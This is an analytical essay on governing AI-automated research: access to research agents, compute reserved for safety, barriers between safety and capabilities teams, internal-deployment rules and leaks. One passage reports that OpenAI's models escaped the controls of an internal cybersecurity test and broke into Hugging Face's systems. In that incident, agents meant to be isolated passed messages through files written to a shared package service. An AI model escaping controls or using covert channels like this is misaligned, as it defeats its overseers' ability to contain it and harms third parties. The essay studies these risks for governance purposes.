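Structured access, a term Shevlane introduced in 2022, means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls instead of letting them download it. The developer can check who its users are, record what they do, refuse some requests and withdraw the service. Anyone with the model's weights (its trained parameters) can avoid all these controls. Anthropic could silently limit Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development only because customers couldn't run the model themselves.

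Differential access gives some people earlier or fuller use of a model than others. It is furthest along in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who want to fix them and the people who want to exploit them. Developers have chosen who gets in by several methods:

- In May 2025 Anthropic added classifiers to its strongest model to block help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes exemptions from such classifiers for trusted users.
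- OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could qualify by verifying their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. Security researchers who wanted a model with fewer restrictions had to ask for an invitation.
- In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It chose about a dozen large organisations to use the model for defence, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.
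- OpenAI's Daybreak, for cyberdefence, and Rosalind, for the life sciences, offer stronger capabilities only to specialists who pass a vetting process, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's safety measures.

These rules mostly check the person or organisation, not the task. That works fairly well in cybersecurity, because a developer can confirm that an applicant runs a bank's network or maintains a widely used program, and so has a reason to look for flaws in it. Safety researchers are harder to identify, because they need the same agents and similar methods to capabilities researchers. A developer would therefore have to check the project as well before giving access to a research agent. For example, it could ask applicants which score the agent will try to raise, then check the agent's records against their answer.

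### Early access for outside safety researchers

AI companies already give some outside safety researchers special access, mainly so they can check the companies' work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw private information about how the companies used them.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers told NPR that the groups' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale,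 said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Some safety researchers want companies to go further and give outsiders access to their best research agents for new alignment work, so that safety research doesn't fall behind.

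How much restricted access would help safety researchers depends on who else has the agent. Suppose a new agent doubles the speed of research, and its developer uses it internally for four months before releasing it. Outside safety researchers who wait for the release do four months' worth of work in that time. With access from the first day, they do eight. The developer's capabilities team does eight months' worth in either case, so early access lets the outside researchers keep up but doesn't put them ahead. To put them ahead, the developer would have to keep the agent from its own capabilities team for a while. If it did so for the first two months, safety researchers would do four months' worth of work in that period and the capabilities team would do two.

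Withholding a model from the staff who will build the next one would be expensive for the company, and no developer seems to have done it. The cybersecurity programmes are a poor precedent because they withhold a model from possible attackers, not from those staff.

Outside researchers would also need computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Even a much smaller gap would mean that an outsider with the best agent could test only a few of the agent's ideas.

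Still, early access has an advantage over training agents to be better at alignment research, because it doesn't require creating a new capability. The main risk is that an approved user leaks the agent's methods or quietly uses the agent for something else. With a few dozen vetted groups working on the developer's own servers, this risk seems manageable.

### Computing power for safety

A company can reserve part of its computing power for safety instead of choosing users. The best-known attempt is the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in July 2023, spread over four years.

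*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and never gave it close to the share it was promised. Leike, who had just resigned as one of the team's leaders, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

The promise was also smaller and vaguer than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had 20 times as much computing power by 2027, the promised amount would be 1% of the total. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get each year, so it could have provided very little for three years and still said it was on schedule.

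A comparable public pledge is hard to find today. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July, but the estimate doesn't commit it to any share. In its scaling policy, the company promises to "resource" ambitious security projects but doesn't specify a share of computing power for them.

A new pledge would have to define safety narrowly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that monitored all its work this way could come close to a 20% target without doing any alignment research. The monitoring may well be worth the extra computing, but it wouldn't help anyone learn to align a more capable model.

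Even a well-defined share of computing power for safety doesn't slow capabilities work if the total keeps growing. Suppose a company uses six of its 100 units of computing power for safety, then doubles the total to 200 and raises the safety share to 20%. Safety now gets 40 units, but capabilities work also grows, from 94 units to 160. A cap on computing power for capabilities would limit this growth, while a reserve for safety only guarantees that safety gets some computing power.

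In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies track how they distribute computing power and report it confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals. With such reports, officials could have seen the shortfall in OpenAI's pledge within months, although they couldn't have done anything about it without a law or a contract.

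### Separate teams for safety and capabilities

A company could also stop its capabilities teams from seeing what the alignment agents discover. Banks have long had similar barriers, for example between staff who advise on mergers and staff who trade shares. Those groups can do their jobs without sharing information, but alignment and capabilities teams usually can't, because alignment research is useful only if it changes the models that the capabilities teams are building.

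Alignment and capabilities teams need the same models. An alignment team has to study the newest model to find its failures, and some alignment training happens during the same reinforcement learning that builds capabilities. The people who run that training have to know what the alignment team wants to add, which is often the alignment method itself.

The two teams also share much of their code. A company could keep a separate copy for each team, but it would have to fix each bug twice, and the safety team's copy might slowly fall behind the system that produces the real models.

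Staff also change jobs and talk to each other, and a rule that stops them from sending files can't make them forget ideas. It is easier to keep agents from carrying ideas between projects, because a company can delete their notes and start each project with a fresh copy. That advantage disappears if the company later trains its models on records of the agents' work. The RSI-Dojo results suggest that a model can learn a lot from such records.

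Technical barriers between agents can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other communicated by writing files to a service that supplied them all with software packages. Those agents had a reason to look for a way out that alignment agents may not have, but any two teams that share infrastructure could have a similar gap in the barrier between them.

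A one-way barrier would be more practical. Safety researchers could see everything the capabilities teams do, but would share their own results only in finished form. For example, an alignment team could hand over training examples, like those Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for Anthropic, without explaining how its agents found them. It could also run a monitor as an internal service without sharing the code.

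Restricting access should slow spillovers somewhat, although a capabilities researcher could work out some methods from the examples. But it would make mistakes harder to catch, and it might reduce the safety team's influence. Engineers may be reluctant to put data they don't understand into an expensive training run, especially if it comes from colleagues who won't answer questions.

### What governs internal deployment

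Most automated AI research is done through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model therefore come too late to affect this research. The leading developers now have some rules for the stages before release, though they wrote most of them to prevent accidents, misuse and sabotage.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, it stays in an isolated environment without internet access, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. During internal deployment, staff can use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.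 OpenAI considers this a large increase in risk.

Before that step, OpenAI tests how well aligned the model is and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work by Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI then adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model does. 日本時事新聞, which describes these steps, reports that an internal advisory group may check the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

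The review takes place when a model moves between stages, but an alignment agent can do all its work, and produce a spillover, within the research stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed a check at that stage, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

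The main developers' safety frameworks also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research:

- Anthropic crosses its threshold if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, but also if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. To illustrate the doubling, it gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold.
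- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, sets its "critical" level at an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or at progress five times as fast as in 2024 that lasts for several months. A model at this level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.
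- Google DeepMind's framework, in the version from September 2025, has one level for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and a higher one for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. The company said it would review the safety case before large-scale internal use at these levels, as well as before release.

Anthropic has now decided that its threshold has been crossed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it based this decision on progress it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that model probably hasn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected progress as well as progress already seen.

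Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, have AI search them for problems, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that can withstand the most capable state-backed hackers, but says it can't commit to them on its own.

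Two state laws also apply to internal deployment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to have similar requirements, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days.

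The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess serious risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's development. The ability to automate AI research is one of the capabilities they should take into account. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear how far the code covers a model that a company only uses internally. To meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) has written a separate framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

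None of these thresholds or legal duties requires a company to find out whether its alignment work raised capabilities. Anthropic's threshold would count such a gain in the overall pace of progress, but wouldn't show that it came from alignment work. A gain from agents' alignment work would look like any other effect of automation, and a gain from people's alignment work would be a reason to think automation wasn't responsible for the pace. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage that a single incident could cause. A method that makes dangerous systems arrive two months sooner doesn't fit that definition, however much harm the lost time may do.

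Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how quickly AI is automating safety research compared with capabilities research, starting with staff surveys and tests of AI research skill. A more demanding version would randomly assign tasks to people with and without AI help. Such tracking would show which kind of research was speeding up more, but a company would still need to test individual alignment methods to learn how much one kind was helping the other.

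### Open weights, leaks and competitors

People who can't use a restricted agent may be able to download one that is nearly as good. *TrainExplorer* gave better software to GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer has usually released its models' weights, and the model then scored slightly higher on PostTrainBench than GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark uses only small models, so the result doesn't show that open-weight agents could improve a frontier model. But it covers the kind of post-training in which alignment and capabilities overlap most. Restricting closed agents would therefore delay this work by about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, and developers can't withdraw weights that people already have.

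Structured access can also leak a model's skills without leaking its weights. A customer can collect an agent's answers and working records and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. OpenAI looks for accounts that do this, including groups of accounts acting together, but these customers try to look like ordinary ones. Blocking them is harder when the agent's normal job is to produce long records of successful research.

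Model weights can leak too. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. If Meta had kept the model on its own servers, approved researchers could have used it but not copied it. But they would also have been less free to study it, since some interpretability research requires direct access to a model's internal activity. A developer could let researchers do that work on its premises, as OpenAI does with its embedded assessors.

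Methods are easier to steal than weights. A large model's weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes, which gives a security team a chance to notice the transfer, while a useful training method may fit in a few paragraphs. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology, *The New York Times* reported the following year. The hacker was able to read about the company's ideas without reaching the systems where it built its models.

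Competitors who don't take part may matter more than thieves. Anthropic cites them to justify refusing to bind itself to its own recommendations for the industry. It argues in its policy that if one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The concern is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. It justifies waiting for others before making the most demanding commitments, such as a long pause, but not refusing easy ones, such as testing alignment methods for capability gains or publishing the share of computing power that goes to safety.

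### One company, several companies or a law

| Control | One company acting alone | Several companies that agree | A legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to research agents | Delays outsiders until a rival offers a similar agent, and can give chosen safety researchers an early start | Prevents users that one member has refused from going to another, and lets members share the work of vetting | Could cover companies that won't join and guarantee access for independent researchers, but couldn't recall published weights |
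| Computing power | Gives safety a share that managers can cut later | Lets members compare their shares, if they define safety in the same way | Could require audits, a minimum for safety or a cap on capabilities work |
| Separate teams | Slows spillovers inside the company, but also the use of safety methods | Reduces the fear that rivals are ignoring the same barrier, though members can't easily check | Could give inspectors access to records and protect staff who report breaches |

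A company acting alone can achieve most by giving its safety researchers early access to its best agents, because the benefit doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Keeping capabilities teams away from those agents would achieve least, because rivals would gain on the company every week and it might give up before the safety work was finished.

Companies have begun to propose joint limits. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a plan from Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman for a series of thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify where the threshold would be or how to pass. A similar agreement could give safety teams a new research agent for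 a fixed time before anyone used it for capabilities work. The companies would have to let someone verify that they complied, and they might need legal clearance, because competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back a product.

A law could cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. But the law would not cover companies in other countries unless those countries passed similar laws, and legislators would struggle to define capabilities work in a way that companies couldn't evade by renaming their projects.

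Legal reporting duties could produce more information. METR's study of Anthropic depended on the company's consent, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full findings. A routine reporting duty would be more useful. California already receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it could ask developers to include the results of capability tests on their alignment methods and the share of computing power that went to safety. The state could keep the details confidential so that the reports didn't help competitors. After a year or two, officials would have the first real evidence of how large the spillovers are and whether they justify a step as burdensome as separating the teams.
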